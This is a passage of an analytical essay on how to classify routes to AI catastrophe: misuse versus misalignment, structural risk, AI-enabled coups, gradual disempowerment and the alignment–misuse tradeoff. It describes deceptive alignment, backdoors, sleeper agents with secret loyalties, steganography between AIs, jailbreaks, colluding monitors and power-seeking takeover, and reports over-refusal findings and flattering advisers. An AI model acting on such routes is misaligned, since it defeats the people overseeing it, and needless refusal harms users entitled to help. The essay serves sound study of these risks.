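The disasters Krueger describes fall in the middle of the table, and they call for different remedies. The threat of liability may deter managers who know about a risk, but managers who never ask need a rule requiring them to test. If nobody could have known about the flaw, neither liability nor a testing rule would have prevented the blackout, and the city would have had to rely on backup power.

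The distinction between intended and unintended harm is still useful, but it differs from the distinction between misuse and accident. Byrnes gives the example of a war with AGIs on both sides, in which humanity dies in the crossfire. The AGIs might have done just what their designers wanted, yet Byrnes would still hesitate to call either side's behaviour misuse.

### Structural risk: a category or a cause?

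Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. That claim makes sense only if structural risk is a category, and the people who use the term disagree about whether it is.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced structure as a perspective on risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Krueger recommends as a primer, also treats structure this way. It concludes, awkwardly for Krueger, that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, because we can examine any risk for the incentives behind it. We can only ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, or how much changing them would reduce it.

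Shah and colleagues do treat structural risks as a separate area. They count a harm as structural only if it arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and would have happened even if a single person had acted differently or a single AI system had been better aligned or controlled. Allan Dafoe is an author of both this paper and the article that introduced structure as a perspective.

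The 2018 Uber crash shows how much the two readings can differ. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it to illustrate the structural perspective, because engineers under commercial pressure had disabled the emergency brake. According to the official preliminary findings, reported by the Los Angeles Times (2018), the brake was disabled "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Both explanations could be true, since a car that keeps braking unnecessarily also makes a poor impression.

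The National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It reported that the car detected the victim 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The software's perception therefore mattered more than Zwetsloot and Dafoe had suggested nine months earlier. The agency found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because of looking at a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests among the contributing factors.

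The crash does not look structural by Google DeepMind's test. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or soften it, so a change in one person's behaviour might have been enough. But it also described the distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the inattention that develops when a machine usually works without help, so another operator might well have been looking at a phone on another evening. Whether one person's behaviour was decisive therefore depends on whether we consider this crash alone or the whole test programme.

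The agency's terms are also relevant to the dispute about blame. It publishes "accident reports" but, under its regulations, does not assign fault, so its use of the word "accident" neither blames nor excuses anyone.

The best argument for a separate category comes from disasters that involve neither malice nor incompetence, because there is no bad actor to stop or fault to repair. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* mentions stories in which capable and well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise stay competitive. Most cases have mixed causes. If researchers release a language model to build their reputations and propagandists then use it to spread falsehoods, incentives explain the release and malice explains the propaganda.

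*Clarifications* sorts risks in this way, but its author later came to think that doing so mostly adds a confusing abstraction. Things can go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, the author wrote in the comments, and often because of a complicated mixture of all three. We could name each disaster after whichever is mostly responsible, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean.

The choice affects planning. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical plan, arguing that each often needs its own approach and that many need new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly provide. That is reasonable if structural risks are a separate set of problems, but a developer cannot fully set them aside if incentives contribute to risks in every category. In an example from the paper, an attacker can switch to a less secure system if one developer adds safeguards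 against misuse and others do not. It seems better to consider incentives on every route, and to keep a separate category for cases where incentives are almost the only thing to fix.

### Misaligned coalitions

A more radical proposal is to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. Ngo (2024) offered it as a provocation in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk that drew on research at OpenAI. As long as AI is a tool, we can easily tell a person who uses it badly from a machine that goes wrong. But a person misuses an AI agent by telling it to pursue a goal on its own, and Ngo argues that events from then on look much the same as if the agent had chosen the goal itself. The two cases differ only at the very beginning, which may not be the part to focus on.

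Ngo's argument has a technical half and a governance half. The technical half rests on pairs of problems that resemble each other.

| Problem with misaligned AI | Counterpart in misuse | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what AI systems do | Monitoring what users do with them | Much of the monitoring infrastructure |
| Deceptive alignment: a system seems well behaved, then switches to a different policy | Backdoors: someone has planted a hidden trigger in the model | Certain inputs radically change the system's behaviour |
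| Steganography: AI systems pass each other hidden messages | Jailbreaking: a user words a request so that it gets past the safeguards | An input leads an AI to do something bad, and only the sender differs |
| Rogue AI | Concentration of power | An illegitimate attempt to gain power |

Ngo argues that the usual categories are too coarse for governance. Armed forces have probably been behind most of the worst biological weapons, Ngo observes, but people tend to think of these weapons as a misuse problem in which terrorists download an open model, one whose weights anybody can obtain. The obvious way to prevent that is not to publish such models. However, a state with a weapons programme will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it, and open models could help everyone else with defence, so the advice might be reversed. Ngo does not show that defenders would gain more than terrorists,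 but the argument requires only the weaker point that "misuse of AI for bioweapons" covers different problems, which may need different remedies.

The same applies to misalignment. A misaligned system on a single server in the Bahamas poses a very different threat from one that a company has deployed to a million people or that a major army uses throughout its ranks.

Ngo would replace both labels with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. The humans or the AIs may be in charge, or nobody may know which. Ngo thinks outsiders can usually tackle the problem in the same way regardless.

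The size of the coalition matters more, although Ngo offers no clear classification. People who worry about small coalitions fear that AI will become too decentralised, while those who worry about large ones fear that it will become too centralised. Ngo suspects that American Democrats worry more about small coalitions and Republicans about large ones, and hopes that a common frame would keep AI safety from splitting in two.

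Shah and colleagues take the opposite view. They separate misuse from misalignment because, they argue, defences against bad human actors differ significantly from defences against bad AI actors. But their plan partly supports Ngo's view. It includes monitoring and access controls against both kinds of actor. It also adapts an exercise from misuse testing, in which testers play the attacker, to find out how much damage a deliberately harmful model could do.

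A developer can train a model to refuse malicious users, but it can't rely on the model when the model itself may be misaligned. Shah and colleagues warn that the AI systems monitoring that model may be misaligned too and fail to report what they see. However, the developer can retrain a misaligned model, but it has no such control over a terrorist. Ngo's pairs work well for monitoring and testing, and less well for training.

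The definition also leaves out a lot. The accidental blackout involved no coalition. A cult that wanted only to kill people would not strictly qualify either, because it does not seek power, although Ngo counts terrorist groups. Somebody also has to decide what is illegitimate, which is hardest when a government extends its powers by lawful steps. Coalitions could replace the distinction between misuse and misalignment, but not a whole classification.

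### A would-be dictator whose AI does not obey

Suppose a general orders an army's AI systems to seize the capital. The systems cut communications, surround the parliament and arrest the ministers, but then stop obeying the general.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a misuse catastrophe seems to require AI that is aligned with its operators to some degree, since they could not otherwise rely on it to carry out their plans. An operator could not use an unaligned AGI to set up a dictatorship. In Krueger's thread, Bensinger considered almost the same case, in which somebody tries to become dictator but fails to solve alignment, and classified it as an accident. Bensinger reasoned that people's intentions for an AI do not matter if they are completely unable to achieve them. Ngo would regard the general and the AI systems as a misaligned coalition from the start, whichever of them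 ended up in control.

Ngo's description is more useful to the people trying to prevent the coup, because Bensinger's label depends on the outcome, which nobody knows in advance. Independent monitoring, a means of shutting the systems down, and a rule that no single officer can command every system would help in either case. Bensinger also expected such a case to unfold much like any other accident. That seems doubtful, because this general has handed over weapons and perhaps switched off the monitoring, while a misaligned system without a human ally would have had to do both itself.

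For the people who train the AI, however, it matters a great deal who is in charge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which lets legitimate authorities correct it or shut it down, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. A submissive system would hand the general the capital and keep taking orders afterwards. A system that accepted correction from the lawful government but refused to help with a coup would have stopped the plot at the first order. Nobody yet knows how to build such a system reliably. Trainers who thought only about a coalition whose leader is unknown would miss that making the AI more obedient prevents the betrayal but not the coup.

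### Can any list be complete?

Kasirzadeh contrasts abrupt catastrophes with accumulating ones, but grants that other causal pathways to existential catastrophe may exist. Kasirzadeh also describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which researchers who study social harms, catastrophic risks and existential risks use separate frameworks, and dangers can build up unnoticed in the gaps between them. Adding another framework does not necessarily close those gaps.

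Critch and Russell's yes-or-no questions and Amodei's catchall leave nothing out, but only because their labels are so broad. A list of mechanisms is more informative, but nobody can prove it is complete, because some mechanisms may depend on inventions that do not exist yet.

Shah and colleagues mention one such possibility, that AI scientists will develop new technologies that favour attackers over defenders. They leave novel risks from superintelligence to future work. They justify this by assuming that AI's general capabilities will not make large jumps without correspondingly large increases in computing power and research effort, so developers can notice new problems and respond. Their plan relies on this assumption in place of a complete list of dangers. If the assumption is wrong, a danger that nobody has listed could arrive without much warning.

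A danger is much easier to deal with once someone has named it, as a historical case in the same paper shows. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they could rule this out by theoretical analysis only because someone had thought of the question.

Sometimes a danger fits a category on a list, but nobody is responsible for it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents that interact with people and with each other, reports that agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners. It also reports that agents can set off one another's behaviour until no single human can reasonably claim responsibility for the result. Shah and colleagues would probably class many such cases as structural risks, which they leave out of their plan. *Agents of Chaos* recommends that builders and deployers at least state what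 human oversight there is, what it can and cannot plausibly achieve, and which failures remain possible. A company can do this while admitting that its list of dangers is incomplete.

### When a distinction is worth making

If the categories overlap and no informative list is provably complete, we need another reason to prefer one way of dividing the routes. A sensible test is whether a distinction changes what someone should do. Shah and colleagues follow this rule when they group risks by the factors that lead to different defences.

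Intent passes the test because Chin's recommendations for intentional harm include checking who the customers are and disrupting malicious use, and neither would help against an honest mistake. Kasirzadeh's distinction between abrupt and accumulating catastrophes also passes. Kasirzadeh argues that abrupt catastrophes call for central control of advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulating ones call for many oversight bodies that watch different sectors and share what they find.

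A developer, a regulator and a court may also need to divide the same routes differently, because they have different measures available. A security team watching for unauthorised commands doesn't need to know whether a general or an AI is behind them, but the team that trains the AI does. An engineer repairing the grid agent can ignore the difference between recklessness and negligence, while a court may have to decide the case on it.

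## Which routes stay open if AI does what its operators want?

Suppose that researchers solve intent alignment completely, so that every AI system tries to do what its operators want, however capable it becomes. The general whose AI systems seized the capital and then stopped obeying would instead keep control of the capital, because the systems would continue to obey.

Solving intent alignment would prevent AI systems from taking over to pursue their own goals, apart from mishaps such as an aligned system building an unaligned successor. It wouldn't stop terrorists from using a system that does what they ask, and it might even make misuse more dangerous. Careless deployment, war, power concentration and gradual disempowerment also remain possible, each for a different reason.

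### A solution that not everyone uses

Developers would still have to apply a solution to alignment. If it worked on every model and didn't reduce performance, they would have little reason to refuse it. But it might let them vouch only for models below a certain level of capability. A company with a rival three months behind would then be tempted to exceed that level, because a more capable model would sell better.

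One objection is that a company which loses control of its own system suffers along with everyone else, so it has good reason to be careful. This is convincing when precautions are cheap and the danger is obvious, but less so when managers think the model is probably safe and, as Krueger argues, most of the harm would fall on other people.

If we assume that every system in the world is aligned, this route closes by definition. A scientific discovery could make that assumption true only if rules or incentives got everyone to use it.

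### Obedient systems on opposing sides

Operators could still come into conflict with one another even if every AI system did what its operator wanted. Two hostile states could each have systems that design weapons, break into networks and plan campaigns exactly as instructed. If one state seemed about to gain a lasting military advantage, the other would have a reason to sabotage its data centres, steal its models or attack before the advantage was complete. If a company built the first such system, foreign governments would try to steal it, and the company's own government might take it over on grounds of national security.

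The number of operators matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty governments and companies each control an aligned AI system capable of causing a global catastrophe, and that each has a 1% chance per year of using it that way. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is about 18% in one year and 87% over ten years.

The assumption that operators act independently is a strong one. Some may hold back for fear of retaliation, and good defences may defeat those who don't, which would lower the total risk. But a crisis could push several operators to strike at once. Having fewer operators would reduce this risk but leave more power with those who remained.

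States could instead share one system, keep it on guarded servers and each hold part of the key, so that it ran only when they all agreed. They would probably all agree to cancer research but not to weapons design. But they would have to negotiate the arrangement before any of them had the system, because afterwards its owner would have much less reason to share.

### Coups that need hardly anyone

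Even dictators need people to serve as soldiers, run the ministries and keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check, even in established democracies. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are best placed to use such systems for a coup. The paper identifies three risk factors.

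One route that stays open is that AI workers could be loyal to a single leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey presidential orders. Their designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots carry out an illegal order that a human army might have refused. Clearer instructions would help, but they are hard to write for a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal.

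Another risk factor is secret loyalty. A chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI systems could order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors. Eventually, the army could be using systems that appear to serve it but actually serve the executive. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them, although in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover.

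Secret loyalty complicates the idea of AI that does what its operators want, because the army and the executive would both consider themselves the operator. A secretly loyal system is aligned with the executive but not with the army. Progress on alignment might let auditors detect this, but only if they can examine the model and its training data and have good enough tools. Forethought warns that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

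The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. Its leaders could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, perhaps arguing that it would make them more productive. They could then use it to hack into the army's robots or to build weapons in secret, with no human staff who might alert the authorities. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* applies these concerns to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and raises the concern that a few private actors now decide who may use strategically important technology.

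A plotter would not need to control a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. After an AI-assisted coup, a strike would achieve little against a government that could replace the strikers with AI. The new ruler could also replace the coup's supporters with AI, and might stay in power indefinitely.

Forethought gives no probability for any of this, and its argument depends on future systems. Several of its paths also require armies to deploy fully autonomous weapons widely, which they may be reluctant to do. Forethought expects military competition to overcome much of that reluctance, but thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low. For example, governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

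Solving intent alignment would leave this danger in place. It would also remove an obstacle for the plotters, because they would no longer risk losing power to AI systems that had only pretended to obey them.

### When states and firms no longer need people

Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to want to seize power, and it could happen even if every AI system served its operator faithfully. The argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explained it in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

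Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their people well for the last two or three centuries mainly because they needed them. Freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth. Once AI does nearly all the work, a state could stop educating its citizens or listening to them and still be as rich and as well armed as its rivals, and it might even gain an advantage. If people's only income is a government payment, they can get ahead only by campaigning for a larger one, which makes politics more bitter and unstable. Governments would then be under pressure to reduce their citizens' influence.

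Employers would face a similar choice. Economists object that people can always find work at some wage because of comparative advantage, since even a worker who is worse at everything frees a better one for more valuable tasks. Duvenaud accepts the principle but replies that employing people has drawbacks besides wages. Few firms would want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and adults could come to seem just as unreliable next to machines, so that letting a human surgeon operate would look irresponsible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts a less dramatic start, with people competing first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI agents working alone.

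The cultural part of the argument is less familiar. In the past, a society whose customs harmed its members tended to weaken or disappear. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. If machines do the work and produce most of the culture, ideas that harm people could spread without weakening the society that holds them.

The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income from resources such as oil rather than on its citizens' labour. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, argues that governments funded by AI companies would likewise lose their incentive to look after people, so they should pass the tax before that happens. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend much of their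 oil income on public jobs and services. But these two may be the better parallel for gradual disempowerment, since their citizens can be comfortable and still have little say in how they are governed. Norway is a counterexample. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that it matters what institutions a country has when the money arrives, although Norway still needs its workers.

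### Who would actually lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, accepts that wages could disappear but points out that people would still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that discusses giving AI systems a corporate form, similarly argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

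Kulveit replies in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that property and taxation both depend on a state to enforce them, so people can rely on them only while the state continues to serve people. Formal power can also outlast actual control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the monarch, who centuries ago had a good deal of control over the money its predecessors collected, now has almost none.

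Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. On this reading, the monarchy's decline looks more like a violent takeover followed by prudent concessions than a gradual drift. The history still supports part of Kulveit's point, because monarchs kept their formal title for centuries after losing their power. But it gives little reason to think that powerful people fail to notice what they are losing.

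This is also the main difficulty that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises. A few dozen people lead the dominant states and AI companies. If alignment is solved, truthful, superhuman AI advisers can warn them that they are about to lose everything. The leaders could then negotiate, and each would have reason to keep their promises because they would deal with one another repeatedly. The post therefore expects disempowerment to stop with a small elite still in charge. It guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The estimate comes from what the post describes as very rough notes, written after a couple of days with the paper.

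If the critic is right, the route stays open but has a different outcome. Most people would lose their influence without anyone having plotted to take it, because the owners of AI let markets and competition run their course. Whether humanity as a whole would then be disempowered depends partly on the definition. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and acknowledge that the scale leaves open how influence is distributed among people. Whether a dozen people still had influence might matter little to an ordinary citizen, but it matters more for prevention, because people can bargain with a small elite that is still in control, or vote it out, at least for a while.

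### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues from a sociological standpoint that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the deterioration, and that they treat society as a passive audience. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke the power looms that threatened their livelihoods, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the AI industry, and radicals who have lost work or independence because of it. Countries would also diverge, and the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, might absorb the shock better than the United States.

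People seem unlikely to give up their influence without a struggle, but it is less clear whether they would win. Jedlička notes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and a strike has leverage because somebody needs the strikers. Protesters have also relied on soldiers refusing to fire on them. If AI replaces both workers and soldiers, even widespread resistance may fail. It could also turn into a civil war.

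*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the problem until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and, if AI is aligned, powerful help in responding. Duvenaud, however, expects a slow decline to end more quickly, in a coup, after people have gradually lost their connection to the state and much of the army has been automated. Waiting is therefore reasonable only while people can still act on what they learn.

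None of this makes it wrong to delegate decisions to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned systems that are wiser and less selfish than we are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Similarly, a patient can decide whether to have an operation and leave the procedure itself to the surgeon.

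### Would aligned AI refuse to help?

Perhaps the best reply to the fear of coups is that well-aligned AI systems would refuse to take part in one, as the soldiers they replaced could have done. Developers already aim for something like this. According to *PowerBench* (2026), Anthropic's policies prohibit helping with the illegitimate concentration of power, and OpenAI's prohibit the erosion of civic participation.

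So far, AI models refuse authoritarian requests inconsistently. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 authoritarian scenarios at six levels of difficulty. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini resisted most of them. xAI's Grok complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek with nearly 80%. At the hardest level, where Hall hid the purpose in computer code and asked for a routine change, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a database for a social credit system without questioning what the database was for.

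Later models may do better at this. A larger problem, which Hall acknowledges, is that such tests use the public version of a model, so they cannot show what an insider could do. A company leader may be able to retrain the model or use a copy without safeguards. Refusal protects against that leader only if the leader can't remove it, so Forethought recommends security that holds even against senior executives.

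Refusal can also protect people who seize power. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) asked models in 18 configurations to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that allowed for justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, though none posed a separate safety risk. In 57.5% of cases they discussed the reason that undermined the rule but still declined to help. Such a system might refuse to help a general stage a coup but, if the coup succeeded anyway, also refuse to help citizens evade the general's decrees.

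People also disagree about whether a model should have a veto at all. When Anthropic set red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in early 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the American defence department, accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over how the armed forces operate, Hall reports. A veto built into a model belongs partly to the company that trained it, so it may not reassure people who worry about the power of AI companies.

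The reply also changes the original supposition that AI does what its operator wants. A system that refuses its operator's order to stage a coup is partly value-aligned, or obeys a law that overrides the operator's orders.

### Would loyal advisers warn people?

Intent alignment seems to offer more protection against gradual disempowerment. If everyone had an AI adviser on their side, it could warn them that they were losing influence and suggest how to vote. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons why it might not be enough.

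People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate. Before a world war, many may realise what is about to happen, and their efforts to prevent it can make it worse. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic because only a few leaders would have to agree, but a section arguing the other side describes an obstacle. Before signing a treaty, one country's AI may need to inspect the other's training data and code to be sure that the other will keep its word. The other country won't allow that, because the inspector might pass on what it finds.

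Duvenaud also doubts that governments would let citizens have fully loyal AI. Almost everybody agrees that a model should not help people build bombs, but a government might also forbid help with an effective protest, and keep unrestricted systems for itself. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) examines the related problem of how authoritarian control of information reappears in what language models refuse to discuss.

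Even without censorship, people may not choose AI advisers that tell them the truth. A system that tries to please its user may learn not to mention unwelcome facts. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines companies selling flattering AI because it is popular, until hardly anyone, including the companies' own staff, hears a serious warning. The post considers this scenario coherent but not very likely, because models will have to be truthful wherever people can check them, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

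Warnings would help less against a coup. If an adviser told a member of parliament that the army's robots had a hidden loyalty, the warning would be valuable before the army deployed them but of little use once they had surrounded parliament.

### Aligned with whom?

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "aligned" to mean different things. The table shows which routes remain under four of these meanings, assuming that the systems reliably have the kind of alignment named in the left-hand column.

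| The system serves | Coup by a leader | Gradual disempowerment | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever operates it | Open, and the leader can rely on the system | Open | Open |
| An institution, such as a state or a company | Harder for one person acting against the institution | Open, if the institution stops needing people | Open |
| Each person who has an adviser | Early warning, but no force to stop it | Less likely, if people listen and can coordinate | Less likely, if leaders listen and can verify promises |
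| People in general | Closed, if nobody can retrain or replace the system | Much less likely | Open, if rivals use other systems |

Distinguishing two meanings of "aligned" partly resolved the dispute between Kulveit and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. The post claims that convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misalignment or end in power concentration. Kulveit agreed if "aligned" means something as demanding as carrying out what humanity would want on reflection, but disagreed if it means only that a system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. The post's author replied that even this weaker alignment would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

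The remaining disagreement was about how institutions work. Kulveit thinks the people at the top of states and large companies are often more like servants of the institution than its masters. On this view, the AI systems inside a government would serve the government, and its leaders would end up approving decisions they had no real part in. The post's author asked why those leaders would not see this coming and change the systems' goals. Kulveit argued that if they did, and the government's AI answered to the president personally, a republic would have become a dictatorship. Forethought prefers that government AI follow the law and serve no party or faction, which would avoid both outcomes. Somebody would still have to decide what the AI does when the president and the courts disagree about what the law means.

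## Does aligning AI make human misuse more dangerous?

Research that makes AI obedient may also make it more useful to a would-be dictator. If so, alignment lowers the risk from misaligned AI but raises the risk from human misuse.

*Misalignment or misuse?*, by the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, examines this tradeoff in detail. They use "AGI" to mean AI that surpasses people at virtually every kind of thinking, which is a stronger sense than Google DeepMind's, and they assume such a system could dominate humanity if it tried.

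### The dilemma

The argument has three premises:

1. If AGI is misaligned and powerful enough to dominate humanity, there is a high risk that it will do so.
2. If AGI of the same power is aligned, whoever controls it gains the ability to dominate everyone else.
3. A would-be tyrant can rely on AGI only if it obeys, at least to some degree.

If all three premises hold, both success and failure at alignment could lead to catastrophe. This tradeoff depends on the third premise. If a tyrant could use misaligned AGI as well as aligned AGI, aligning the system would not make misuse more likely.

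The philosopher Simon Friederich argued for the second premise in 2023. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present it, his argument follows from the definition of intent alignment, since completely aligned AGI will try to subjugate everyone else if its operators want that. Friederich also expected this danger to last longer than the danger from misalignment, which would almost disappear once people reliably aligned AGI. Misuse would remain possible as long as aligned AGI existed. Its first operators might use it to fight poverty, but power could corrupt them, and others would eventually replace them.

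### Would misaligned AI seek power?

The first premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Whether a system's goal is to cure diseases or make paperclips, it can do more with money, computers and influence, and very little if somebody switches it off.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that this exaggerates how useful power is. To judge whether an action promotes a goal, we have to compare it with the alternatives, and extreme power generally serves a goal no better than moderate power. Trying to disempower humanity also has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add, on the objector's behalf, that specialised work may achieve more than a general pursuit of power. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems might do best to work on theorems.

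They reply that whether more resources help a system depends largely on its goal. "Have fun tonight" is soon satisfied, but "maximize pleasure" has no limit in space or time, so more resources always help. Developers have strong incentives to build systems with such open-ended goals. A system that can do many things at once also doesn't have to choose between specialised work and gaining power, just as people look after their health in many ways even though drinking water may be the most important thing they do to stay alive.

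Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a sufficiently superior AGI could disempower humanity easily. That follows almost directly from their assumption about its abilities. The argument applies much less to a system only slightly more capable than people, which might fail and be shut down, and so might have good reason not to try.

Another objection is that AGI might never pursue a single goal relentlessly. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, may instead produce a bundle of habits that different situations trigger, much like people's quick intuitions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the same training can also produce an ability to plan. They expect anything worth calling AGI to have this ability, because planning is such a flexible way to solve problems, and a system that plans can work out that power is useful.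 Even a system that ran entirely on habits might have learned the habit of acquiring power, since training selects habits that work.

Neither reply proves that misaligned AGI would try to take over, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument is credible. They also think that such a system would be too dangerous to build even if instrumental convergence is wrong. They compare the situation to learning that superintelligent aliens capable of enslaving or annihilating humanity are on their way to Earth, and that nobody can predict what they want. Few people would be reassured by the thought that the aliens might be peaceful.

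However, the objections weaken the dilemma, because a misaligned system that relies on habits, or whose goals are easy to satisfy, could pose less risk of a takeover.

### Would people misuse AI that obeyed them?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with the power that aligned AGI would give them. They argue that even if most people are not malicious, an AGI with many users will probably have some who want to do harm. If only its designers control it, everyone depends on the designers' good will or on somebody supervising them closely. Supervision is also dangerous, because a dictator or a criminal government could force the designers to do what it wants.

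Friederich's argument from the definition of alignment has a gap, though, because it assumes that the system serves its operators. If an AGI shares only one group's goals, people outside that group have no protection, because the system gives their interests no weight. If the group is a company's board, nearly everybody is unprotected. But if the group includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is left out, and the definition no longer implies that alignment enables misuse.

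Alignment also comes in degrees. An AGI might be aligned well enough not to take over but too unreliable to support a dictatorship, because running a police state takes years of obedience. Another system might have dangerous goals of its own but obey just often enough to help with one catastrophic act, such as releasing a pathogen, which may take only a few successful requests.

The risk of misuse also depends on whether the system's goals change when its operators' goals do. A statically aligned system shares its operators' goals now but may not later, while a dynamically aligned one adapts as their goals change. Suppose a government trains an AGI to run public services, and a year later its leaders decide to cancel elections. A dynamically aligned system would adopt the new aim, while a statically aligned one would not. But static alignment can turn into misalignment if the operators change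 their goals for good reasons and the system keeps its old ones.

Because of these cases, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the tradeoff depends on circumstances and is not an inescapable dilemma. Alignment does not by definition make misuse more likely. Whether it does in practice depends on how researchers align systems, who has access to them and what rules those people must follow.

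### Which methods make a system easier to misuse?

The table summarises their assessment of five kinds of safety research. They describe the subject as necessarily speculative.

| Method | What it does | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Trains a model towards answers that people, or another model, prefer | Makes it easier, though training against harmful answers is a partial counterweight |
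| Representation engineering | Alters a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait such as honesty | Makes it easier |
| Corrigibility | Makes a system accept correction from outside | Makes it easier if the wrong people can do the correcting |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile | Need not make it easier, and may prevent some of it |
| AI control | Keeps a system safe even if it tries to subvert its safeguards | Need not make it easier, if researchers can avoid other drawbacks |

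Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim that some alignment methods contribute to misuse, which is a stronger claim than that they fail to prevent it. Users often get past a model's safeguards, but that alone does not mean that the safeguards helped them. Developers use feedback to make models helpful, honest and harmless. The first two qualities make a model a better source of dangerous information, and only the third works against that. A model trained for none of these qualities would arguably be much less dangerous in the first place.

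Anyone who has the model can also use alignment methods on it. Representation engineering can make a model more honest or less honest. The 2022 paper that introduced constitutional AI, a form of feedback training in which a model supplies the feedback, acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". A small amount of further training can overwrite what the developer instilled, so a system that at first served everyone may end up serving the person who retrained it.

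The methods a person can use to misuse a model therefore depend heavily on their access to it. Anyone who can send it messages can use them to try to bypass its safeguards. Retraining it with feedback requires at least a service that lets customers adjust the model, while representation engineering requires access to its internal activity, which normally only the developer has. If the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, outsiders can use both retraining and representation engineering.

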